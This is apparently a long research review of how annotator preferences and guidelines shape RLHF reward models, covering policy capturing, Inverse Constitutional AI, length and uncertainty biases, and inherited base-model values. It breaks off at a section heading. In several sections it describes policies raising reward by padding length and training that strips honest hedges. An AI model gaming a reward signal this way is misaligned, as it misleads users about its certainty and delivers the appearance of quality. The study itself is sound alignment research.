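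Suppose the fitted weights are −1.2 for each extra factual error and +0.4 for each extra 100 words. If two responses were the same length and one had an extra error, annotators would pick that one 23% of the time. If it were 300 words longer, the two effects would cancel out and annotators would pick it half the time.

A company can compare such weights with its guidelines. Under NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines, length should have a weight close to zero once the regression also includes helpfulness, correctness and clarity. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use of treatments?*, a plan for a study of physicians, similarly proposes counting those who give weight to information that doesn't predict a treatment's benefits or harms.

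The check fails if the regression leaves out a feature that matters. Suppose the longer response is also the more complete one in 80 of 100 pairs, and the shorter one is more complete in the other 20. An annotator who looks only at completeness will choose the longer response 80% of the time. A regression that includes length but not completeness will give length a large positive weight, and the company will wrongly conclude that the annotator favors length. The company can tell which feature the annotator follows only from the 20 pairs where the two conflict.

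When two features tend to occur together, common measures of their importance can disagree, even if the regression includes both. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends using the weight per unit of each feature, such as per 100 words, because it should stay the same when the correlation between features changes. Random choices by careless annotators shrink all the weights toward zero, so a small weight on correctness may mean that annotators ignored correctness or that they chose erratically. The ratio between two weights is often more informative than either weight alone.

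### Whether people know their own weights

Policy capturing also lets researchers test self-insight. They ask people how much weight they give each feature, often by having them divide 100 points among the features, and compare the answers with the fitted weights. The classic finding is that people describe their own weights poorly and believe they use more features than they do. Slovic and Lichtenstein highlighted such discrepancies in an influential 1971 review.

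John and Edwards (1978) reviewed the studies again in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* and rejected that conclusion. The evidence they reviewed is mixed. When people judged the prospects of developing countries from four indicators, far fewer indicators detectably affected their judgments than they said they used. In a 1972 study of investment decisions, stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.79 for business students but only 0.34 for stockbrokers. Slovic, who led that study, suggested that the students had recently learned to evaluate stocks step by step, while the brokers did it more or less automatically.

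A study of job preferences found a similar difference. For people with experience of the jobs, fitted weights predicted overall judgments better than stated weights (average correlations of 0.80 and 0.62). For people without experience, stated weights predicted better (0.67, compared with 0.41 for fitted weights).

John and Edwards argue that stated and fitted weights should be compared by whether they lead to the same verdicts, rather than by how closely the weights themselves match. People do better on that test. In one study, participants judged applicants for graduate school on seven features. Their stated weights accounted for 53% of the variation in their judgments, compared with 66% for fitted weights and 39% for equal weights. For judgments about financial aid, which used three features, the figures were 74%, 80% and 62%.

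However, this test can be too easy to pass. When good features tend to occur together, almost any set of weights ranks the options in nearly the same order, so even someone with little self-insight can state weights that predict well. John and Edwards themselves point out that weights matter most when the options involve trade-offs.

People seem to have some idea how much weight they give each feature, but less when there are many features or when practice has made judging automatic. If the same is true of annotators, those with months of experience may be worse than newcomers at explaining their choices. None of these studies asked people to judge chatbot responses, though, and many of the samples were small.

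### Asking a language model to propose the rules

Slovic could take the 11 factors from a financial report, but nobody supplies such a list for chatbot responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had a language model write one. In Constitutional AI, a model labels responses by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues reversed this by starting from existing labels and searching for a short list of principles that would let a model reproduce them. Their method has five steps:

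1. A language model reads a pair of responses and the annotator's choice, and proposes rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
2. A program groups rules that have similar meanings.
3. The program picks one rule at random from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs. For each pair, the rule favors the first response, favors the second or isn't relevant.
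5. The researchers discard rules that don't help predict the labels or that apply to less than 10% of pairs. They rank the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones, and keep the top few.

To test a constitution, the researchers give it to a language model and measure how often its choices match the annotators' choices.

The method worked on small sets of labels generated from known rules, including a preference for lemon over raspberry ice cream. Findeis and colleagues also tested it on human labels from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labeled by four annotators. This was harder because GPT-4o already agreed strongly with these labels without a constitution, so high agreement with one revealed little about the constitution. The researchers therefore reversed every label. GPT-4o then matched only 27% of the test labels without a constitution, but 66% with one extracted from 65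 other reversed labels. The constitution clearly contained information about the labels, although GPT-4o still got a third of them wrong when using it.

The researchers also looked for biases in larger datasets. From 400 candidate rules, they picked those that looked undesirable and checked how often each predicted people's choices. The table shows results for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two responses, and for PRISM. "Match" is the share of choices that a rule predicted correctly in the pairs where it applied.

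| Rule: select the response that… | Arena: match | Arena: pairs where it applied | PRISM: match | PRISM: pairs where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% | 97.1% | 57.7% | 96.9% |
| provides a numbered list | 62.3% | 45.5% | 71.6% | 17.7% |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% | 11.4% | 49.1% | 31.2% |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 23.1% |
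| emphasizes neutrality over information | 40.8% | 10.2% | 58.0% | 46.2% |

The language model probably treated the rule in the first row as "select the longer response", because it applied the rule to 97% of pairs, and it's implausible that nearly every pair contained an overly long response. The row is therefore weak evidence that people like bloated answers. Choosing the longer response 57% of the time is only a mild tendency, and it could come entirely from longer responses being more complete, since the method scores each rule separately and doesn't control for the others.

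Findeis and colleagues say they can't show whether annotators used any of these rules, and that different constitutions may explain the same labels equally well. They argue that an undesirable rule is still concerning if it predicts the labels. That is reasonable, since a reward model trained on the labels could learn the pattern whether or not annotators used the rule.

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) also used a language model to explain people's choices, but to build a general catalog of reasons. GPT-4o read 18,319 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and suggested why people had preferred the winner in each. It then sorted the resulting 4,469 differently worded preferences into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data. The most common were clarity (48% of choices),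 thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%), relevance (15%), engagement (11%) and innovation (5%). Most choices were assigned two categories.

More than 89% of the 4,469 phrases fall into the 21 categories, which shows that GPT-4o's explanations fit a short list. According to the paper's summary, the categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals, but that is a much stronger claim than the figure supports.

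To check the explanations, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people some of the pairs, told them which response had won and asked why. The participants picked GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. But they hadn't made the original choices, so they were guessing at the voters' reasons, as GPT-4o was, and may have favored the same plausible explanations. If a voter had picked a response for its length, both might well have attributed the choice to its thoroughness. Inverse Constitutional AI at least tests its explanations by checking whether they predict choices.

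### Features from the responses themselves

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) identifies differences between responses before considering which response won. This keeps a language model from inventing a reason for a choice it has already seen. The paper separates measurable preferences, the ways responses in a dataset differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict choices.

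The researchers first convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, which is a small neural network that must rebuild its input from a few active features. The network has 32 features per dataset, with about four active for a typical pair, which encourages each feature to represent something distinct.

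The features have no names at first, so in the second step a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the difference, for example as "uses emojis". Another language model applies that description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.

The third step is a logistic regression much like the one in policy capturing:

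P(y1 preferred) = sigmoid(a + b × z + c × length difference)

Here z is the value of one feature, and b shows how strongly it predicts choices between responses of equal length. The researchers convert b into a change in win rate. They studied seven datasets and concentrated on five:

| Dataset | Who chose | Features that raised the win rate | Features that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's annotators | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7%) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14%); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14%) |
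| PRISM | People discussing values and controversial topics | Neutral, formal tone (+9%) | Refusing to give an opinion (−14%); definitive opinions (−8%) |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Visitors to the site | Headings, lists and bold text (+19%) | Refusing the request (−31%) |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in conversations about values | Actionable steps (+17%) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34%) |
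| Reddit | Forum users | Anecdotes and encouragement (+10%); slang (+7%) | – |

Preferences in different datasets were often opposite. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Training a reward model on a mixture of such datasets may therefore combine contradictory standards, even if every annotator was consistent.

None of these results measures how often annotators departed from guidelines. Visitors to LMArena had no guidelines, so they broke no rule by voting against refusals, although a company with a safety rule would have good reason not to use their votes. Anthropic's annotators had some instructions, including one to favor honest answers. Their dislike of uncertainty would conflict with this instruction if the model was unable to answer, but not if it could easily have answered. The feature doesn't distinguish these cases. Movva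 and colleagues worry that a model trained on the labels could simply learn to avoid expressing uncertainty.

In the sustainability result, annotators were apparently rejecting irrelevant material, which most guidelines would tell them to do. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with what the user had asked. A short description of the result can misleadingly suggest that annotators were hostile to environmental concerns, although 75% of them described themselves as politically center or left.

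Movva and colleagues used all the features together to predict choices, with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the full text reached 0.766. On average, the features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is impressive for a few readable features.

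The unexplained part may include some of the most important criteria. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether a response is correct. So the method is a poor way to check whether annotators followed a truthfulness rule, although it should work better for rules about tone, format or refusals.

It can also find only preferences that the responses let annotators express. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and often differed in whether they engaged with a topic at all. Community Alignment used one model, with instructions to give answers reflecting diverse values, so its responses differed more in content. If both responses in every pair are equally safe, the choices can't show whether annotators would follow a safety rule. A company can run the first two steps before it pays for labels,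 to check that its pairs will test the rules it cares about.

With enough labels per person, researchers can also fit separate weights for each annotator. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses in paragraphs did much worse overall than those with bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. An average weight would have hidden this minority. If a company's guidelines favor paragraphs, it should check whether the guidelines or most of its annotators are wrong.

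### How much written criteria can predict

A list of criteria may predict choices imperfectly because the list is too short or poorly chosen, or because people respond to qualities that are hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from software and mathematics to fiction and jokes, along with records of how people had received them, including votes, prizes and acceptances. They used these records to create 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which academic papers won awards.

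For each task, they compared three models:

- The **verifiable model** uses only checks that a computer program can run, such as whether code passes its tests.
- The **articulable model** adds written criteria that a language model applies, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives.
- The **full model** learns from the text itself, together with the scores on all the criteria.

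The difference between the articulable model and the full model is the articulability gap. Spangher and colleagues express it as a share of everything the full model can predict beyond chance:

gap = 1 − (AUC of articulable model − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories in a Reddit writing forum, the articulable model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore accounted for 57% of the full model's improvement over 0.5 (0.165 / 0.292), leaving a gap of 43%.

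| Task | Share that written criteria predicted | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| "Best of" lists of creative writing | All | None |
| Votes on jokes | About 85% | About 15% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% | 36% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% | 39% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% | 42% |
| Votes on short stories | 57% | 43% |

The remainder ranged from 8% to 28% across software tasks and from 8% to 26% in mathematics. It tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision, and it was larger for popular votes than for expert selections.

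The researchers did a good deal to check that they hadn't simply missed some criteria. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the articulable model's AUC for short stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and by their estimate even an endless search would raise it only to 0.668. To estimate what a longer search would add, they adapted a method that biologists use to count animals. If a new round of searching mostly turns up criteria already on the list, few are probably left:

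value of missing criteria ≈ G × m / (1 − m)

G is the improvement from the latest round, and m is the share of its proposals that were new. If the latest round added 0.004 to the AUC and a quarter of its proposals were new, the missing criteria would add only about 0.001 more. This assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, though they could still miss a rare but important one.

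The full model may also have an unfair advantage if it learns patterns unrelated to quality. Spangher and colleagues looked for such patterns and corrected for them. As they removed more of them from the short-story task, the full model's AUC fell from 0.79 toward 0.73, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on how thorough the correction was.

People can express some of the qualities that make up the gap. Two people read 50 texts per task that the full model rated much higher than the articulable model did, and tried to say what the texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. A guideline writer could easily ask for all of these, but the language model didn't reliably recognize them. The researchers say they haven't shown the gap to be tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have but can't state.

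The results may not carry over to paid annotators, who read guidelines before choosing. The researchers suggest that people under observation tend to give preferences they can put into words, which would make the gap smaller for annotators. But the criteria in this study came from searching through the choices themselves, so guidelines that a company writes in advance would probably predict fewer of them. The results therefore don't show that 43% of annotators' choices in creative writing can't follow any written rule. Still, the study gives companies a reason not to count every choice their criteria fail to predict as a departure from the guidelines.

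### Annotators' own explanations

A company could also ask annotators for their reasons. NVIDIA required reasons of 10 to 50 words for HelpSteer3-Preference, and Wang and colleagues counted how many contained words linked to each attribute in the guidelines.

| Attribute | Examples of words counted | Share of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | clear, relevant, repetitive, format | 49.5% |
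| Correctness | accurate, wrong, missing, information | 49.4% |
| Verbosity | concise, detailed, thorough, length | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | helpful, useful, instruction | 16.5% |
| Complexity | simple, basic, depth | 9.2% |

Under the guidelines, length should normally have no direct effect on ratings, yet 31% of explanations used a word linked to it. Some of these explanations may have followed the guidelines, so this share is not the rate of departure from them. An annotator who praises a "detailed" answer may mean that it contained information the user needed, which counts as correctness under the guidelines. Annotators could also legitimately mention length when two responses were otherwise tied. The share was highest for coding (38.0%), where NVIDIA had asked annotators to check that programs contained enough comments.

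The low figure for helpfulness doesn't show that annotators ignored the top criterion either, because the instructions told them to avoid vague explanations, and "more helpful" is very vague. The counts also depend on how much people write. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where explanations were more than twice as long, 46.5% contained a word about verbosity. Wang and colleagues note that their word lists miss many relevant remarks, so the figures are better for comparing criteria than for measuring how often annotators used them.

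Even a perfect count would show only how annotators explained their choices afterward, and they knew which criteria were approved. Research on self-insight suggests that such explanations are partly true but tend to include more criteria than the person used.

Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down their reasons, so Movva and colleagues could compare these explanations with the inferred criteria. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four features active in that pair. When the researchers substituted four random inactive features, 33.3% still matched. The explanations and the inferred features clearly overlap, but a third of the explanations were general enough to match features unrelated to the pair.

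Comparing annotators' explanations with a regression on their ratings can reveal influences they don't report. If they rarely mention formatting but the regression gives it a large weight, formatting may affect their ratings without their noticing, or they may not want to admit that it does. Formatting may also just accompany something they do care about.

### Testing causes with edited responses

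Language models may add errors by describing a feature badly or by applying the description in a way that people wouldn't. The check in *What's In My Human Feedback?* filters out descriptions that do no better than chance, but with 300 pairs, even a weak correlation of about 0.18 would pass. A company should have people apply the descriptions to some of the pairs without knowing which response won. This would catch a description like "overly lengthy" that the model applies to almost everything.

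Better descriptions still wouldn't separate features that occur together. *What's In My Human Feedback?* controls for length but tests the other features one at a time, so an apparent preference for headings may be a preference for the well-organized content that comes with them. The design of the old stockbroker studies avoided this problem. According to John and Edwards, Slovic gave each of the 11 factors two levels, which makes 2,048 possible companies. He had the brokers rate 128 of them, chosen so that the main factors varied independently and a strong balance sheet, for example, was as likely to come with a poor sales record as with a good one.

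Researchers can do something similar with text by editing responses. They take a pair, A and B, and make a second version of A that differs in only one feature, such as extra words that add no information. They then randomly assign each annotator to compare B with either the original A or the padded A. If the original wins 50% of the time and the padded version wins 58%, the padding raised A's win rate by eight percentage points. Padding should never help a response under NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines, so this rise would be strong evidence that annotators departed from those guidelines.

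Putting the two versions of A side by side, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, is simpler but makes padding easy to spot. Comparing each version with a different response is closer to annotators' ordinary work, but it takes more labels. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point change, researchers would need about 1,560 labels for each version, spread over many pairs. At 50 cents a label, the test would cost around $1,600.

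The edits need checking too. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may add a useful fact or a new mistake, and then the experiment no longer tests length alone. Its wording may also make the edited version sound different. Researchers can have the model rewrite both versions, padding only one, and have people confirm that the content is the same.

Editing two features of a response at once can reveal interactions that a separate weight for each feature would miss. Slovic found that both of his brokers gave some factors more or less weight depending on the others. Annotators probably do this too, since Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone made crowdworkers overlook factual errors. Researchers could test for this by writing four versions of a response, with and without an error, each in a cautious and a confident tone. If the error lowers the win rate by 20 points in the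 cautious version but only 5 in the confident one, annotators are penalizing errors less when the tone is confident. A company that looked only at the average penalty would conclude that its annotators cared moderately about accuracy, and would miss that they often failed to apply the accuracy rule to confident responses.

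## Do reward models learn the guidelines or the annotators?

Reward models learn from annotators' choices, so they learn the guidelines only as far as those choices reflect them. But because a reward model averages over thousands of labels, its rankings can follow the guidelines more closely than the annotators' own. It can also miss a criterion that annotators applied well, or keep a bias from the language model it was built on.

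### The loss has no term for the guidelines

The standard training loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which contains scores and a record of who won. Suppose annotators judge the same kind of pair many times and choose y1 with probability p. If d stands for r(x, y1) − r(x, y0), the average loss is

−p log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − sigmoid(d))

The slope of this expression is sigmoid(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(d) equals p. Solving for d gives

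r(x, y1) − r(x, y0) = log(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds that annotators choose y1. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) write the Bradley-Terry model in this form in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. If annotators choose y1 95% of the time, the difference in scores approaches 2.94. At 75% it approaches 1.10, and at 40% it approaches −0.41. These values are the same even if the guidelines require y1 every time. In the 40% case, the reward model learns to score y1 below the other response, contrary to the guidelines, even though training has worked as designed.

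The result assumes plenty of labels, a model flexible enough to distinguish the pairs that annotators treat differently, and choices that one score per response can explain. (If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits.) Real reward models fall short of these conditions, but the dependence on labels is easy to observe. Balagopalan and colleagues' classifiers, for example, gave different outputs depending on the kind of label they were trained on, although the underlying rule was the same.

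### Right on every pair and still biased

A reward model can side with the guidelines every time and still pass on a bias. Imagine that the guidelines favor one response in every pair, and that one response is always longer. Let g be +1 if the guidelines favor y1 and −1 if they favor y0, and let l be +1 if y1 is longer and −1 if y0 is. Annotators choose the response that the guidelines favor 95% of the time when it is the longer one, but only 75% of the time when it is the shorter one. A simple linear reward model predicts their choices from

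r(x, y1) − r(x, y0) = a × g + b × l

When the response the guidelines favor is longer, a + b = log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. When it is shorter, a − b = log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. Solving the two equations gives a weight of about 2.02 for the guidelines (a) and 0.92 for length (b).

Because 2.02 is larger than 0.92, the reward model scores the favored response higher in every pair. If that response is longer in half the pairs, the annotators' adherence is 85% and the reward model's is 100%, so an auditor who checked only which response scored higher would find no errors.

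But the policy writes new responses, which may not resemble those pairs. When two drafts follow the guidelines equally well (g = 0), the longer one scores 0.92 points higher, so a policy that already follows the guidelines can raise its score only by writing more. If each further step in length adds another 0.92 points, three extra steps (2.77 points) more than offset the 2.02 points lost by breaking the guidelines.

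How far the policy goes depends on the penalty for drifting from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that training would reach if it worked perfectly:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy writes the short draft and the long draft equally often. After training, it would write the long one this often:

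| Strength of penalty (β) | Share of long drafts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 98% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the policy writes the longer draft as often as the reward model predicts annotators would choose it. With a weaker penalty, the policy almost always does what annotators only moderately prefer.

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still train different policies. Developers usually judge reward models by how often they rank test pairs correctly, and both models would get the same score on that measure.

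### Priorities after each stage of training

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much of the annotators' priorities survives training. They had already given each of their 21 principles a weight, based on how often human labels sided with it when principles conflicted. They then computed the same weights for reward models and language models, ranked the principles by weight, and compared each ranking with the human one:

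discrepancy(a, a′) = pairs of principles that a and a′ rank in opposite order / all pairs of principles

Statisticians call this the normalized Kendall tau distance. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones, and 50% on average for unrelated ones. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 10% means 21 pairs are in the opposite order.

The researchers fine-tuned reward models on each dataset, starting from two open language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. They used the reward models to train policies, then asked each policy which of two responses was better. The table gives the discrepancy from the general human labels, with standard errors.

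| Who or what made the choices | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 14.3% (±4.8) | 15.9% (±3.7) |
| Mistral reward model | 20.5% (±5.8) | 16.1% (±3.9) |
| Llama language model, before RLHF | 69.0% (±5.0) | 51.3% (±6.7) |
| Llama language model, after RLHF | 71.2% (±4.3) | 51.9% (±6.3) |
| Mistral language model, before RLHF | 39.1% (±7.0) | 42.3% (±6.2) |
| Mistral language model, after RLHF | 43.9% (±7.6) | 48.2% (±6.9) |
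| People asked only about helpfulness | – | 25.6% (±4.3) |
| People asked only about safety | – | 32.1% (±3.9) |

The reward models came fairly close to the human ranking. On the PKU data, they were closer to the general human labels than the labels people gave when asked only about helpfulness or only about safety. That fits the derivation, since a reward model should reproduce whatever priorities are behind its labels. The most downloaded reward model for each dataset, which was also trained on other data, was further away (28.4% and 36.3%).

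The policies were much further off, at 44% to 71% on HH-RLHF and 48% to 52% on the PKU data. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to transfer human discretion to language models. However, the models were almost as far from the human ranking before RLHF began. Every change during training was smaller than the standard error of the figure before or after, so the experiment gives no evidence that RLHF moved the models' priorities.

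The way the researchers questioned the policies may also matter. RLHF trains a policy to write responses that score well, not to compare two responses, so a policy could learn to write what annotators like and still compare other responses badly. Some of the other results suggest that these small models handled the question poorly. Before RLHF, the Mistral model went against a consensus of principles in 8% of cases on HH-RLHF and 59% on the PKU data, and it's hard to think of a set of values that would explain the difference. The Llama model did so in 66% of cases on HH-RLHF, which is worse than chance. A fairer test would check which principles the policies' own responses follow before and after training.

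### Length as a shortcut

Length is the best-known surface cue that reward models exaggerate. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets. Annotators labeled only one of them, WebGPT, which has long answers to general questions. The labels for Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, came from users' votes, and a program generated the labels for RLCD, a set of conversations.

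For each dataset, the researchers generated eight responses to the same prompt and measured how strongly the reward correlated with their length. They then trained policies and compared outputs of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the reward gain remained.

| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
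|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

WebGPT's annotators barely favored longer answers, but nearly all the reward that the policy gained came from writing more. Its average output grew from 100 tokens to 230. (A token is a word or part of one.)

The earlier example helps explain how such a mild preference can produce such a strong correlation. Suppose the labels stay the same, but the reward model can't recognize which response the guidelines favor, perhaps because that requires checking facts, so it has only length to go on. Annotators choose the longer response 95% of the time in half the pairs and 25% of the time in the other half, or 60% overall, so the reward model gives length a weight of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. That is less than half the earlier weight, but the model now picks the longer response in every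 pair, and its adherence to the guidelines drops from 100% to 50%.

A strong correlation with length can therefore mean that the reward model learned little else. This seems to have happened with WebGPT, where the reward model matched 61.5% of the test labels, not far above the 55.7% from always choosing the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs and found that the model barely distinguished between the two responses in most of them. When it made a confident prediction, it usually favored the longer response, including in most of its confident mistakes. After they balanced the WebGPT data so that neither longer nor shorter answers had an advantage, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, which is close to guessing.

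The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs only for being close to a target length. Policies trained this way beat the starting model about as often as policies trained with the real reward models did (56% and 58% of the time on WebGPT). The judges were language models and may have favored longer outputs, but length alone did not determine their choices, because picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those outputs were longer.

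*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a general theory that could explain why a model would settle on length when the labels contain better information. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the combined size of the model's description and the data's description given that model. A complex feature is worth learning only once it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model, so networks learn simple shortcuts first and move to complex features as data accumulates.

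In the example, describing each label takes about 0.97 bits using length alone and 0.55 with the guideline feature added, a saving of 0.42 bits per label. If the guideline feature itself takes 10,000 bits to describe (an invented figure), adding it shortens the total description only after about 24,000 labels. If the rule applies to only one pair in a hundred, that rises to about 2.4 million. By this reasoning, a reward model would learn rules for rare cases last, even from annotators who applied them perfectly. But Marty and colleagues' theory concerns neural networks in general, and a reward model starts from a language model that already represents many complex features, so it may need far fewer labels to learn a rule.

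### Newer reward models

Later work confirms that reward models can rely on cues more than people do, but the effect of length is no longer always in the same direction. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the exaggerated cue correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with the choices of four reward models (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

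The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the response with more jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it, a weak preference similar to the one for length in WebGPT. However, different people labeled the training data and judged the rewritten pairs, so the gap between −0.12 and +0.36 combines the models' exaggeration with any difference between the two groups. Flattery was an exception, since the reward models chose flattering rewrites about as often as people did. The strong preference for flattery in the study came from general-purpose language models acting as judges.

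In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, where a longer answer can still be correct. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The correct answers averaged 171 words in their concise versions and 477 in their verbose versions, and the incorrect answers averaged 184.

The oldest of the five, a small model from the OpenAssistant project, usually chose correctly when the correct answer was verbose but did no better than chance when it was concise, apparently because it rewarded length. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Penalizing a correct answer for its length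 violates most guidelines as clearly as rewarding padding does, and the annotators' taste for detail can't be the cause of this penalty.

All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. Adding the same admission to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues didn't trace the source of this bias, but it plausibly comes from annotators. Movva and colleagues found that expressions of uncertainty lowered a response's win rate in Anthropic's data, and the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed most errors in assertive responses. An error that annotators don't notice doesn't lower the log-odds that they prefer the response.

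Cues can also be connected, so that penalizing one changes another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of the newer reward models and subtracted points for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the damage came from the penalty. Hedges add words, so a penalty on length favors dropping them. If a company's guidelines call for both brevity and honest uncertainty, training for brevity could make the model less honest about its uncertainty.

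### Preferences that neither side supplied

Reward models learn some things that are in neither the guidelines nor the labels, such as false certainty about contested pairs. If annotators split evenly on a pair, the log-odds are 0 and the two responses should get nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models instead scored the responses in such pairs about as far apart as those in pairs on which annotators agreed.

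Developers often cause some of this by training on the majority vote, which records a two-to-one split the same way as a unanimous choice. But Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on every annotator's label separately. This is probably because each pair has only a few labels, so the model's scores depend on what usually wins in similar pairs. Either way, the reward model strongly favors one response in cases where the guidelines may have left annotators free to choose either, and the policy learns that preference.

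A reward model's preferences also come from the pretrained language model it is built on. Developers almost always start with an existing language model, usually replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and train it on preference labels. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed presumptions behind this practice, including that a reward model's preferences come only from the data collected to train it. Two later studies contradict this presumption.

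*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and another to versions of "Freedom". The same developer trained both on the same preference data, but built the first on Google's Gemma and the second on Meta's Llama.

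Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed this up with 54 versions of the question and word lists that psychologists had validated. The lists cover two broad kinds of value, agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, as expected if the models differ in values and not just in their familiarity with certain words.

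The researchers found the same split in the language models themselves, before anyone had turned them into reward models. They also used the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. If π is proportional to π_ref × exp(r / β), then

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt

so the difference between any two language models implies a reward that would turn one into the other. They calculated this reward for moving from Gemma to Llama, weighting each word by how likely the models were to use it, and compared 21 combinations of model sizes. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21.

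Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data could remove the difference by training their own reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, stabilized about a third of the way through and never closed. In other runs, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference, but reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Two reward models from another team showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

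The tests used one-word answers, and ordinary preference labels rarely address whether love is better than freedom. Most labeling guidelines don't address it either. I expect inherited values to matter most in such gaps, because training does not push the model away from its starting point there. The same reasoning applies to subjects that the guidelines cover but the labels hardly touch. If a company has a careful rule about politically sensitive questions but only a few dozen relevant labels, its reward model may keep the base model's leaning instead of learning the rule. The leaning could agree with the rule, but the company would have to test for that.

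Fein and colleagues found two other similar effects. Reward models gave systematically higher or lower scores to responses whose wording resembled that of particular language models, and their scores also depended on the order of answer options. Guidelines are unlikely to ask for either, and the study doesn't establish whether the effects come from the labels, the base model or the training method.

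### When averaging brings the model closer to the guidelines

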